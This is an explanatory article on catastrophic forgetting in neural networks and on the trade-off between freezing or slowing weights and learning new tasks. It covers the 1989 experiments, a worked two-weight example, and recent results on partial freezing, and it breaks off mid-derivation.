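# Freezing or slowing old weights to prevent catastrophic forgetting, and the cost in new learning

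## What catastrophic forgetting is and the two simplest remedies

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp drop in a neural network's performance on earlier tasks when it trains on a new one. Much of the older literature calls it catastrophic interference. A task here is a set of training data with its own measure of error, which the network learns in one stretch before starting the next task. Psychologists documented the problem in the late 1980s in networks of about a hundred units. The problem persists in larger networks. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), an overview of the field, deep networks almost completely lack the human ability to learn new skills without damaging old ones.

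The two simplest remedies limit changes to the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. Freezing holds chosen weights at their current values while the network trains on the new task. Lowering the learning rate lets the weights change, but by less at each step. Both remedies preserve old knowledge by keeping the weights near the values they had after the old task. But the network also learns the new task by changing its weights, so limiting those changes makes the new task harder to learn.

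### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A neural network consists of layers of units joined by connections, each with a weight that multiplies the signal passing along it. The network in the best-known early experiments had 28 input units, 50 "hidden" units in the middle and 24 output units. Every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, for a total of 2,600 weights. Each hidden and output unit also had a bias, an adjustable number that makes the unit easier or harder to activate.

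Training needs a number for how wrong the network is, and that number is the loss. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, scored a network's answer by taking the gap between each output unit's value and its target, squaring the gaps and adding them up. The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. To bring the loss down, training moves each weight the opposite way:

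θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move for a given gradient. Training repeats this step many times.

*The Importance of Modeling for the Future of Molecular Studies of Learning* (O'Reilly and McClelland, 2000) illustrates the effect of the learning rate η with a single weight. The weight rises when its input is on and falls when the input is off, and the input is on 70% of the time. At a learning rate of 1, the weight reflects only the latest trial. At 0.1, it still fluctuates with each example. At 0.005, it settles smoothly towards the long-run frequency. A high rate therefore means fast learning but a short memory, even with one weight and one fact to learn.

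Suppose the network has learned one task and starts on another. The gradient in the update rule then comes only from the new task's loss, so training will make an old answer worse whenever that makes a new one slightly better. This happens because ordinary networks use the same weights for both tasks. Murre (1992), in *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks*, traced nearly all the interference in one well-known set of simulations to overlap in the hidden layer. Roughly half the hidden units respond to any given input, and as few as two active units in common can be enough to erase the earlier item almost completely.

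Adding hidden units to these small networks made no real difference to forgetting. Hetherington and Seidenberg got much the same results with 13, 25 and 50 hidden units, and when Murre went from 5 hidden units to 20, recall of old items got slightly worse. Extra units don't help much if training still spreads every item across half of them.

### The experiments of 1989

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen gave the problem its name in a 1989 book chapter, *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*. They ran two experiments.

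One experiment used arithmetic. The network first learned the 17 "ones" facts, the single-digit sums in which at least one number is 1. Once it got them all right, it was trained on the 17 "twos" facts and no longer on the full set of ones. Its score on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos, 30% after two, about 20% by the fifth, 1% by the tenth, and 0% by the fifteenth.

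The way the network represented digits made a clash likely. Each digit switched on three neighbouring units out of twelve, and 1 and 2 shared two of their three units. As a result, 1+5 and 2+5 were nearly the same input but needed different answers. Accounts disagree on whether the second set included 1+2 and 2+1, which belong to both families. Murre leaves them out, but the twos total 17 facts only if they are included.

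Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the experiment with two non-overlapping sets of 16 sums and averaged the results over five runs. The number of correct answers on the ones sums fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos, and to 2.8 after five. The effect therefore doesn't depend on a particular starting point.

They doubted that the old knowledge had really gone. After 40 passes through the twos, they retrained the network on the ones, mixed with a new set of threes. Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 97.5% in five passes, but the network did about as well on the threes in the same five passes. Over 25 passes, however, it made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes, and a control network trained on both sets from scratch showed no such gap. The weights had therefore kept some knowledge of the ones, even though the network could no longer produce the answers.

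McCloskey and Cohen's other experiment copied a 1959 study of human memory by Barnes and Underwood, so its results could be compared directly with people's. *APECS* (McLaren, 1993) describes the design of the 1959 study. People first learned the A-B list, eight pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective (for example, "dax" and "regal"), until they had every pair right. They then learned the A-C list, which paired the same syllables with new adjectives, to better than 90% accuracy. When they were asked for the original adjectives again, they still got about half. Control groups suggested that the passage of time alone did not explain the drop.

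The network got an extra input showing which list was in question, so in principle it could keep the two apart. But even minimal training on the second list destroyed nearly all of the first, and given "dax" with the marker for list one, the network produced the adjective from list two. Yet when training alternated between the lists, the network learned both perfectly. Weights that served both lists therefore existed and the network could reach them, but training on one list and then the other led to different weights.

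Hetherington and Seidenberg objected that the comparison with people was unfair because children don't learn arithmetic in separate blocks. Schoolbooks keep mixing old sums in with new ones, and when the two researchers did something similar, the network kept most of what it had learned. This was an early form of replay, the mixing of old examples into new training. The objection is a good one against the arithmetic experiment as a model of childhood, but it is weaker against the word lists, where people also learned in strict sequence and still remembered half. Those people did, however, have a lifetime of other learning, while the network started from random weights.

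### The first attempts at both remedies

McCloskey and Cohen tried to eliminate the interference by changing the learning rate, freezing some of the connections, varying the number of hidden units, training on the first list for longer than necessary, and altering the target values for the output units. None of these changes reduced it to a level they considered satisfactory.

This supports only limited conclusions, because later accounts of the chapter do not specify which connections McCloskey and Cohen froze or the range of learning rates they tried. The only recorded rate is 0.25, which Hetherington and Seidenberg used to match the original settings. McCloskey and Cohen thought it conservative, but a standard handbook of the time recommended one divided by the number of input units, here 0.036, or about a seventh as much.

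There are also reasons to expect crude versions of both remedies to work poorly. If training continues until the network has mastered the new list, a lower learning rate may mostly mean that the network takes more steps to reach roughly the same weights. Freezing some connections leaves the others free to change. If the weights into the hidden layer are fixed, for instance, changes to the weights out of it can still overwrite every old answer. These are conjectures about why the 1989 attempts failed, but the attempts do show that neither remedy works automatically.

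### Stability and plasticity

Stability is how well a network keeps its performance on old tasks when it trains on new ones. Plasticity is its ability to learn a new task, measured by the performance it reaches within a given training budget. The stability-plasticity dilemma is the difficulty of building a learner that learns new material without losing the old.

The idea predates the experiments, and later writers trace it to the psychologist Donald Hebb. They cite his 1949 book for a "sensitivity-stability" dilemma, in which a memory must respond to new input without being disrupted by it. Gail Carpenter and Stephen Grossberg gave the problem its present name, the stability-plasticity dilemma, in the 1980s, in work on networks that compare each input with their stored categories and assign a new unit when none matches. By the end of the 1990s, reviewers treated catastrophic forgetting as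 an extreme case of this problem, which any model of memory has to face.

A lookup table and an ordinary neural network are at opposite ends of the trade-off between stability and generalisation. A lookup table is perfectly stable because adding an entry never changes another, but it can't answer for an input it hasn't stored. An ordinary network generalises well to new inputs because its items share weights, but this sharing also means that learning new items disturbs old ones.

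Most of this literature is about too little stability. Martial Mermillod and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that too much stability is also a failure, because a learner with entrenched early knowledge may be unable to learn new things later. Freezing an entire network prevents forgetting, but it isn't a success because the network can no longer learn.

O'Reilly and McClelland argued that the brain can't learn well with a single learning rate. It has to learn fast to remember a single event, which may not happen again, but slowly to extract general patterns, so that no single event counts for too much. On their view, the brain therefore has two systems, a fast hippocampus and a slow neocortex. This theory about brains doesn't show that an artificial network needs two systems, but it suggests that looking for one right value of η may be a mistake, and that different weights might need different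 rates.

### One update rule for both remedies

The ordinary gradient step uses the same η for every weight. Giving each weight its own rate takes only a small change:

θ ← θ − D∇L_new(θ)

L_new is the loss on the new task, and D is a diagonal matrix whose entries d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on are the learning rates for each weight. If every entry equals η, this is ordinary training. A zero entry freezes its weight, and a small entry slows it. Freezing is therefore the limiting case of a low learning rate, and the two can be mixed in many ways across the weights. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known later method, takes a similar approach by penalising movement most in the weights that matter most to old tasks.

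The rule also shows where the price comes from. Write gᵢ for the new-task gradient at weight i. For a small step, the new-task loss falls by approximately

d₁g₁² + d₂g₂² + d₃g₃² + …

No term in this sum can be negative. Cutting any dᵢ therefore gives up some immediate progress on the new task, unless gᵢ happens to be zero, and setting dᵢ to zero gives up that weight's whole contribution. For the old task, write hᵢ for its gradient at the same weight. The old-task loss changes by approximately

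−(d₁h₁g₁ + d₂h₂g₂ + d₃h₃g₃ + …)

These terms can be positive or negative. Where the two tasks' gradients for a weight have the same sign, the step helps both tasks, and slowing that weight only reduces the benefit. Where the signs differ, the step helps the new task and hurts the old one. After thorough training on the old task, the hᵢ are all close to zero, and the damage depends on how sharply the old loss curves upward as the weights move away. A good choice of D would slow the weights whose movement hurts the old task and leave the others alone, but it is hard to tell which weights those are.

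McLaren built an early version of this, in which each hidden unit had its own learning rate that rose and fell during training. When the network was given a new pair, the hidden units competed, and the winner got a high rate while the rest stayed near zero. If part of that pair later appeared without its old answer, the winning unit's outgoing weights kept their values because their rate was near zero. The unit's bias changed instead, switching the unit off until it was needed again. With lists of eight pairs, the network learned the second list and could still give every answer from the first to within 0.1 of its target. In a harsher test, with two pairs per list and each pair learned once and never revisited, the correct answers still ranked highest, but weakly. Using one hidden unit per pair made sense because the associations were arbitrary. It is less obviously suitable for tasks with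 common structure, where sharing units allows a network to generalise.

### The two measures

Any claim that a remedy works needs two numbers. Let P stand for performance on a task, such as the percentage of correct answers:

new-task gain = P_new after training − P_new before training

old-task loss of performance = P_old before training − P_old after training

The second of these is the amount forgotten. It is a different thing from the loss L that training reduces, despite the shared word.

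The people in Barnes and Underwood's study gained about 90 percentage points on the new material and lost about 50 on the old. McCloskey and Cohen's network gained a similar amount but lost nearly everything it had learned before. A network with every weight frozen would have zero gain and zero loss, so it would look like the best of the three if only the loss were reported.

We can measure how much new learning a remedy sacrifices by comparing its gain on the new task with the gain from the same amount of unrestricted training. The amount of training matters because the remedy may only slow learning, in which case the network will catch up if given, say, twice as many steps. If it never catches up, the remedy has kept it from learning part of the new task.

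Scores after training also need to be compared with an untrained network's score. Murre's simulations measured how closely the network's output matched a random pattern, and an untrained network already averaged a correlation of 0.863. After learning ten patterns strictly one after another, the network did worse on the earlier ones than an untrained network. A raw correlation of 0.8 would have hidden this because it looks high but is below the untrained average.

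## A two-weight example of the trade-off

A network with two weights, u and v, is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs and one output, which is u times the first input plus v times the second.

In the old task the first input is on, the second is off, and the correct answer is 1. The output is then just u. Taking the loss as half the squared error gives

L_A = ½(u − 1)²

Training from u = 0, v = 0 ends at u = 1, v = 0, where L_A is zero. The weight v doesn't move because its input is off throughout.

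### A compatible new task

In the new task both inputs are on and the correct answer is 3:

L_B = ½(u + v − 3)²

The second input is on only for the new task, like the list marker in McCloskey and Cohen's word-list experiment. At u = 1, v = 0, the output is 1 instead of 3, so L_B starts at 2. Any u and v that add up to 3 solve the new task, and u = 1, v = 2 also solves the old one.

Ordinary gradient descent does not reach that pair. The gradient of L_B with respect to each weight is the error u + v − 3, so every step raises u and v equally. The sum has to rise by 2, so each weight rises by 1 and training ends at u = 2, v = 1. The model now fits the new task perfectly, but L_A has risen from 0 to 0.5.

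*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) analyses the general case of linear models with more weights than any one task needs. In such models, gradient descent run to convergence reaches the new-task solution nearest to the starting weights. Here it reaches (2, 1), about 1.41 from the start, rather than (1, 2), which preserves the old task but lies 2 away. Staying close to the old weights therefore does not guarantee that the model keeps its old performance.

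With u frozen, only v changes, rising to 2, and both losses end at zero. Learning is slower, however, because each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − η, compared with 1 − 2η when both weights train. After ten steps at η = 0.1, L_B is 0.243 with u frozen and 0.023 with both weights training. The difference disappears with enough training, and doubling v's learning rate would remove it altogether.

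Slowing u works nearly as well as freezing it. If u's learning rate is a tenth of v's, u covers one eleventh of the gap and v covers the rest. Training ends at about u = 1.18, v = 1.82, with L_A ≈ 0.017, about a thirtieth of the damage from unrestricted training. Each step removes a fraction 1.1η of the remaining error, compared with 2η in unrestricted training.

The benefit depends on protecting the right weight. If v gets the low rate instead, u changes the most and L_A ends at 1.65. If v is frozen completely, u has to go all the way to 3 and L_A reaches 2, four times the damage with neither weight protected. This may partly explain why freezing "some connections" helped so little in 1989.

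### One lower rate for both weights

Without knowing which weight matters, the obvious move is to lower the rate for both. The table compares the results on the compatible task.

| Training on the new task | u | v | L_A | L_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Equal rates, to the end | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| u frozen, to the end | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| u at a tenth of v's rate, to the end | 1.18 | 1.82 | 0.017 | 0 |
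| Both at η = 0.1, 10 steps | 1.89 | 0.89 | 0.398 | 0.023 |
| Both at η = 0.01, 10 steps | 1.18 | 0.18 | 0.017 | 1.335 |
| Both at η = 0.01, 100 steps | 1.87 | 0.87 | 0.376 | 0.035 |

Ten steps at the low learning rate of 0.01 cause forgetting of 0.017, the same as selective slowing. But they reduce L_B by only a third, whereas selective slowing brought it to zero. A hundred steps at the low rate reach almost exactly the same point as ten at the high rate.

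A uniformly lower rate mostly just stops the same journey earlier. Every equal-rate run moves along the straight line from (1, 0) to (2, 1), and at each point on that line

2√(2L_A) + √(2L_B) = 2

The learning rate doesn't appear in this equation, so a given new-task loss comes with the same amount of forgetting at any learning rate small enough that the steps don't overshoot.

Returning to the old task changes the outcome. If, after the first round, we retrain on the old task and then on the new one again, L_A ends at 0.125. After another such round it is 0.031. The weights are approaching (1, 2), much as McCloskey and Cohen's network learned both word lists when training alternated between them.

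How much two tasks interfere depends on the angle between the directions in which they push the weights. The old task pushes along u alone and the new one along u and v equally, so the angle is 45°. Evron and colleagues proved that two tasks that the same weights can solve cause no forgetting, whatever their correct answers, only when all such angles are 0° or 90°. After one pass through each task, worst-case forgetting under their formula peaks at 45°. With many repeated passes, the worst case shifts to nearly aligned tasks, because each pass corrects so little.

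### A conflicting new task

Now take the marker away. The new task has the same input as the old one, first input on and second off, but the correct answer is 3:

L_C = ½(u − 3)²

This loss also starts at 2, but v no longer has any influence on it. If we freeze u, L_C stays at 2 however long training lasts. If we train u to the end, L_C falls to zero and L_A rises to 2. Everywhere in between,

√(2L_A) + √(2L_C) = 2

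At u = 2, for instance, both losses are 0.5. No choice of learning rates, frozen weights or stopping time gives losses below this curve, and a lower rate only slows movement along it.

Such a curve is a Pareto front, the set of outcomes at which neither loss can fall without the other rising. *PMF-CL* (Nair, Eryilmaz and Liu, 2026) describes continual learning in these terms. When the tasks share a best set of weights, the front shrinks to a single point and there is no trade-off. Otherwise, some forgetting is inevitable, and somebody has to decide how much each task counts. Weighting each task by its number of examples gives the same answer as training on all the data at once. If both tasks have the same number of examples, u = 2 and the total loss is 1, half the total at either end of the curve.

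Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, found the same trade-off in linear models with 24 features. On one conflicting pair of tasks, unrestricted training raised the old-task loss by 13.94. A method that blocked every weight change that affected the old task kept the old-task loss at practically zero but left the new task with a loss of exactly 13.94, so it shifted the loss to the new task without reducing it.

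Störk prefers worse performance on the new task to forgetting the old one, because forgetting is irreversible while unfinished learning can be made up later. That is reasonable when the old data are gone and the new data are still available. But in the two-weight network, later training on L_C would run into the same conflict unless something else changed.

Switching the marker back on for the new task turns L_C into L_B, which the network can solve without forgetting. The conflict therefore depends on whether the network can tell the tasks apart, as well as on the answers they require. Störk proves a general version for a single linear predictor with squared error. The unavoidable error grows as the tasks' answers differ more and as it becomes harder to tell from the input which task applies. It is zero if the input identifies the task.

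The old answer may also be out of date. If the truth has changed from 1 to 3, we want L_A to rise. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Forgetting is Everywhere* that a measure of forgetting shouldn't count justified changes of belief, and define forgetting as a loss of information the learner already had. The simpler measure, which compares old-task performance before and after, can't distinguish such a loss from a justified change.

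### Why neither remedy can tell the cases apart

At the starting weights, the compatible and conflicting tasks differ only in the new-task gradient at v, which is −2 for the compatible task and 0 for the conflicting one. In both cases, the old-task loss and its gradient are zero, the new-task loss is 2, and the new-task gradient at u is −2. A rule that freezes or slows u based only on these shared values must treat the two tasks alike, although freezing u is ideal for the compatible task and prevents all learning on the conflicting one.

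*The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) explicitly assumes that at least one set of weights minimises the loss on every task. Learning all the tasks without forgetting is possible only if such a set exists, and even then training can miss it, as gradient descent on L_B shows. In general the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

Many pairs of tasks probably fall between these extremes. Störk shows that even when training can't reach the new task's best weights without raising the old loss, it can still lower the new-task loss part of the way if some direction reduces that loss and leaves the old one unchanged. Only part of the forgetting is then avoidable.

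### Estimating forgetting from curvature

The example extends to larger networks through an approximation that Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, used to explain forgetting. Write Δw for the list of changes that new training makes to the weights. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the old-task loss at its minimum, which records how sharply that loss curves in each direction. With the old-task gradient close to zero there, curvature supplies the leading term:

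forgetting ≈ ½ΔwᵀHΔw ≤ ½λ_max‖Δw‖²

Here λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of H, the curvature in the steepest direction, and ‖Δw‖ is the distance moved.

In the two-weight network, H has a 1 for u and zeros everywhere else. The estimate on the left is exact because the loss is quadratic. It gives 0.5 for the move to (2, 1) and 0 for the move to (1, 2). The bound on the right gives 1 and 2, so it ranks the harmless move as worse. The bound accounts for how far the weights moved but assumes they moved in the worst direction. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that this assumption is less realistic in big networks, since a random move among many weights is almost perpendicular to any one direction.

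They also measured curvature (λ_max) and the distance the weights moved in small networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits and then the same digits with the pixels shuffled. One training recipe combined dropout (randomly switching off units during training), small batches and a falling learning rate. Using it on the first task cut λ_max from about 7.7 to 2.2, and using it on the second cut the distance from about 175 to 74. The forgetting score was 19.4 with the recipe on neither task, 12.5 with it on the second only, 4.8 with it on the first only, and 1.6 with it on both. So curvature and distance both mattered. But with the reported figures, the bound predicts more forgetting when the recipe is used on only the first task than on only the second, which is the opposite of what they measured.

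The curvature of the old loss can't fully explain forgetting, because it is fixed before the new task arrives. In the example, H is the same in both cases, but forgetting is 0.5 after full training on L_B and 2 after full training on L_C. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) reports that in trained networks, too, forgetting of a fixed first task varied significantly with the choice of second task.

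The estimate is only as accurate as the quadratic approximation. When Störk trained a linear output layer on fixed features, the estimate matched the measured forgetting to within rounding error across 160 pairs of tasks. When the earlier layers change too, the curvature varies between the old weights and the new, so the exact formula requires averaging H over the path between them. In deep networks, the correlation between the simple estimate and actual forgetting dropped to about 0.4.

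Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the estimate on language models with 60 million weights, which they fine-tuned (trained further) on computer code. The estimate was usually too high. It was close at low fine-tuning rates but became steadily less accurate as the rate rose, so for these models it is better treated as a rough upper limit than as a forecast.

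### What the example leaves out

In the two-weight network, runs that reach the same new-task loss forget the same amount regardless of learning rate, but real networks don't behave this way. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) found in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that language models fine-tuned at higher learning rates lost more of their general ability at the same training loss.

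They then reproduced the effect in a network not much more complicated than this one, with 100 effective weights, each the product of two adjustable numbers. Starting from weights suited to an old task, they trained it on a new task until the error was almost zero. The network lost much of what only the old task needed when the steps were large, but small steps kept it closer to its old weights and fitted the new task equally well. Because each effective weight is a product, the curvature changes as the weights move, whereas it stays constant in the two-weight example.

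Theories that treat training as a smooth flow have the same limitation. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) notes that the learning rate only rescales time in its smooth-flow analysis, although a higher rate deepened the temporary collapse of old knowledge in its experiments.

The example also leaves out noise. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the gradient is partly random. Over t steps, the systematic part of the movement is proportional to tη. The random parts partly cancel, and the square of their sum grows as tη². Forgetting depends on squared movement, so the forgetting from noise is proportional to tη², at least in directions where the new task doesn't pull the weights back. In the two-weight network, that direction is along the line u + v = 3, where L_B stays at zero while u, and therefore L_A, can drift.

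*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern at three learning rates. The rate at which a model stopped using rules dropped from its new training data depended on tη. The loss of information from its internal activations, as measured by simple classifiers trained to read them, depended on tη². Ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and a hundred steps at 0.01 have the same tη, so they make about the same progress on the new task. But tη² is 0.1 for the first run and 0.01 for the second, so on this account the second run would have one tenth as much forgetting due to noise.

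## Freezing part of a trained network

In the two-weight network, freezing u was ideal for the compatible task because we knew the old task depended on u alone. Real networks have millions or billions of weights, and nobody knows exactly which ones an old task depends on. In practice, people freeze whole layers or other large blocks and train the rest.

### How partial freezing works

Choose a set S of weights to train. At each step, compute the gradient of the new-task loss as usual, set every entry outside S to zero, and update with what is left:

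θ ← θ − ηP_S∇L_new(θ)

P_S is a projection, a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each weight in S and a 0 for each frozen weight. The update is the earlier rule with a separate rate for each weight, where every entry of D is either η or 0. The frozen weights also need to be exempt from weight decay, a common setting that shrinks weights slightly at each step even when their gradient is zero.

Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026), in *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, derive a simple bound on progress under this rule. If the loss is reasonably smooth and η is small enough, each step lowers the loss by at least

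(η/2)‖P_S∇L_new(θ)‖²

Frozen weights contribute nothing, as in the earlier small-step estimate. Training stops once the part of the gradient inside S reaches zero, even if the loss is still high. This happened immediately on the conflicting task with u frozen.

### Choosing what to freeze

The most restrictive common choice is to freeze everything except the output layer, or head, which turns the network's last internal features into answers. A milder choice is to freeze the early layers and train the later ones. In transformers, the networks behind language models, we can also freeze all the attention modules, which move information between positions in the text, or all the feed-forward modules, which process each position separately.

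The usual reason for freezing early layers is that they hold general features, such as edge detectors in image networks, which a new task can reuse. Later layers are more specialised to the old task, so they seem the natural ones to change.

Experiments on language models don't support this very well. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) describes a test that trained Qwen2-7B, a 28-layer model, on five tasks in turn. Training only the last five layers taught the model little and caused little forgetting. Training the first 23 and freezing the last five taught it about as much as training all 28, with much less forgetting. Shifts in the model's output probabilities came mainly from the late layers, which may be why freezing them helped.

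Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, also found that early layers were often the most sensitive to the new task. Sensitivity generally fell with depth and rose again in the last layers. They kept the original weights fixed and trained small added matrices, which they put only in layers whose output pointed in a clearly different direction from their input. In Llama-3.2-3B, adding matrices to every layer raised the average maths score from 55.0 to 65.8 but cut the common-sense score from 59.1 to 43.8. When they added matrices only to the selected layers, the maths score rose slightly more, to 66.9, and the common-sense score fell much less, to 58.1.

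*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found some support for adapting only the middle layers. In OLMo2-13B, confining similar additions to those layers kept the model closest to its original predictions, but the advantage over adapting every layer was only about 1% on the measure used.

Part of the explanation may be that the best layer to train depends on what is new about the task. Bindra and Panwar (2026), in *Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks*, start from the fact that a layer's gradient is the product of the activity coming up from the input and the error coming down from the output, so the gradient is zero if either is zero. In a deep network without nonlinearities, training on an entirely unfamiliar kind of input with a familiar kind of answer initially changes only the first layer, while training on a familiar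 input with an entirely new kind of answer initially changes only the last.

Image networks follow this pattern loosely. Bindra and Panwar trained only one stage of ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, at a time. When they gave familiar images a different old label, training the output layer disturbed old answers least in 10 of 15 tests. When they gave old labels to images from unseen classes, training an intermediate stage disturbed them least in all 15.

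The amount frozen matters too. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an exploratory test on BERT, an older 12-layer language model, with three runs per setting. Forgetting was still high when the first ten or eleven layers were frozen, and fell sharply only when more than about 95% of the weights were frozen. With all 12 layers frozen, it was 3.1%.

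### What freezing guarantees

Freezing a weight fixes its value, but the network's old answers stay exactly the same only if everything they depend on, from input to output, also stays the same. A frozen layer's output can still change if an earlier layer gives it different inputs.

*What Should We Freeze?* (Aguilar, 2026) tested partial freezing in VGG-8, a small image network that had learned to classify photographs and then had to learn digits. One version cut the connections from trainable units into frozen ones, so new training couldn't change what the frozen units received. With 70% of units frozen, chosen by how much they contributed, old-task accuracy after training was 57.3%, compared with 32.6% for unrestricted training at a twentieth of the learning rate. New-task accuracy was about 81%. When the connections were left in place, choosing the frozen units this way preserved less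 old-task accuracy than choosing them at random.

Even with the connections cut, freezing only 40% of the units left old-task accuracy at 18.5%, well below the low-rate run. Partial freezing can therefore preserve less old-task accuracy than training the whole network at a low rate, if the unfrozen part trains at a high rate. The connections are harder to cut in transformers, because every layer reads from and adds to a shared representation.

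Batch normalisation can also change a network's old answers, even if every weight is frozen. It rescales each unit's activity using a mean and a variance, and during training it normally keeps running averages of both for later use. These averages drift towards the new data, so they have to be frozen too.

Unfrozen batch normalisation may explain a puzzling result in Casciotti and Mesaros (2026), *Investigating catastrophic forgetting in sound event classification*, though they didn't isolate the cause. They trained a convolutional network on 30 kinds of sound, then on four further sets of five, adding new outputs to the head each time. When they froze all the convolution and batch-normalisation layers after the first task and trained only the head, average forgetting was 0.1 to 0.2 points of mean average precision (a score for how well the network ranks clips containing a sound above the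 others). When they instead protected every convolution kernel (the small filters that make up the convolution layers), forgetting was 3.8 to 8.1 points.

The design made forgetting unlikely when only the head was trained. Each class had its own output with its own weights, and the training loss covered only the current classes, so the old outputs' weights received no gradient. The score also ranks clips for each class separately, so it never compares a new class's output with an old one's.

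More surprisingly, training only the head also gave the best results on new classes. It scored 5.2 to 8.7 points below a network trained on all the data together, compared with 18.2 to 22.5 points below when every kernel was protected. Protecting fewer kernels generally made both forgetting and new learning worse. The features learned from the first 30 classes apparently suited the other 20, which came from the same dataset, and retraining those features on five classes at a time may have made them worse. Casciotti and Mesaros didn't include unrestricted training in the comparison, so we can't tell how much new learning freezing gave up.

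Bindra and Panwar show more directly what separate outputs protect. They taught ResNet-18 a new response on a reserved output, with the normalisation statistics frozen. Training only the output layer left the relative probabilities of the five old classes exactly unchanged. Training the whole network lowered old-class accuracy by a median of 18.5 points when the new items were familiar images and 31.0 points when they came from unseen classes. But the exact guarantee covers only comparisons among the old classes, so if the new output competes with them, it can still outscore the correct class on an old image.

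When the new task has to use the old outputs, training only the head can be the worst choice. Bindra and Panwar made 20 successive additions to a six-layer image network, each assigning new images to old labels. The median loss of old-class accuracy was 42.4 points when only the head trained, 14.2 when every layer trained, and 10.0 when only the fourth layer trained. The fourth-layer runs also learned slightly more of the additions than the runs that trained every layer (89 of 100, against 83), so learning less doesn't explain their smaller loss.

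### What freezing costs

Because the frozen weights cannot change, the network has to solve the new task partly with features learned for the old one. If the frozen lower layers produce the same activity for two inputs, training the layers above cannot make the network give them different outputs. Bindra and Panwar prove an extreme case for linear networks. If the frozen lower layers turn a new input into zero activity, no change to the upper layers affects the output for that input.

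The cost in new learning may appear only on examples that weren't used in training. Bindra and Panwar trained a network on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, then taught it to assign the old labels to images of 5 to 9. Training only the first layer, instead of every layer, reduced the median loss of old-digit accuracy from 23.8 points to 0.70. But accuracy on unseen images of the new digits rose from 38.3% to only 48.0%, compared with 59.0% when every layer was trained. Restricting training to the first layer therefore lost more than half the improvement.

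Weights can also become stuck without anyone freezing them. Zilly, Achille and colleagues showed in *On Plasticity, Invariance, and Mutually Frozen Weights in Sequential Task Learning* that weight decay can drive connected weights to zero together. Each weight's gradient is multiplied by the others, so once all are zero, none can recover. This can prevent the network from learning tasks that need substantially different features. Resetting these weights improved retraining when there was enough new data. Deliberately frozen weights impose a similar limit until we unfreeze them.

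### Accuracy and forgetting by trainable depth

Iordache and colleagues measured this loss in new learning at several depths. They trained only the last 1, 2, 3 or 6 blocks of ResNet-18, or all 8, on five datasets. They split CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, into ten tasks of ten classes each. The other four datasets contain simple greyscale images of digits, characters or clothing, and each was split into five two-class tasks. They ran every combination with 11 task orders and always gave the network a label showing which task a test image belonged to.

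They combined each depth with five methods for reducing forgetting:

- Online EWC is a form of elastic weight consolidation, and SI also penalises movement in important weights.
- LwF keeps the new network's outputs close to the old network's.
- GEM stores old examples and alters updates that would increase their loss.
- DER is harder to identify, because the paper introduces it as a method that expands the network but later describes it as replaying stored outputs.

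The table gives results on CIFAR-100, with final accuracy first and forgetting second, both in percentage points.

| Method | Last block | Last 2 | Last 3 | Last 6 | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online EWC | 52 / 2 | 59 / 2 | 62 / 2 | 64 / 3 | 65 / 3 |
| LwF | 62 / 5 | 70 / 8 | 75 / 8 | 79 / 7 | 80 / 7 |
| SI | 57 / 4 | 61 / 9 | 62 / 14 | 62 / 18 | 63 / 18 |
| GEM | 52 / 15 | 55 / 21 | 57 / 26 | 61 / 26 | 71 / 16 |
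| DER | 63 / 2 | 71 / 3 | 75 / 3 | 79 / 3 | 80 / 3 |

Final accuracy depends on how well the network learned each task and how much it later forgot. There are ten tasks, and the network has had no time to forget the last one, so adding nine tenths of the forgetting score to final accuracy gives the average of the best accuracies reached on each task. By this measure, training all eight blocks instead of one improved learning by 14 to 20 points, depending on the method. With SI, the average best accuracy rose from about 61% to 79%, but final accuracy rose by only 6 points because more forgetting offset most of the gain.

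The result was reversed on Fashion MNIST, the clothing dataset, where all five methods had lower final accuracy when the whole network trained than when only the last block did. With LwF, accuracy fell from 91% to 82% as forgetting rose from 10 to 21 points. One trainable block was enough for these easy two-class tasks, so training the rest mostly added forgetting.

These numbers are limited evidence about trained networks because the ResNet-18 started from random weights, so the frozen blocks never learned anything. The restricted runs on CIFAR-100 therefore built on random features. A network with useful early layers would presumably lose less by freezing them.

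The methods' ranking also changed with depth. On CIFAR-100, GEM was tied for last when only one block was trained but third when all eight were, while SI went from third to last. Iordache and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The average τ across depths ranged from 0.49 on Fashion MNIST to 0.79 on KMNIST, a set of Japanese characters.

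Their explanation is that freezing affects the method as well as the new task. If Ω is the term a method adds to protect old knowledge and λ is its strength, the gradient used for training is

P_S∇L_new + λP_S∇Ω

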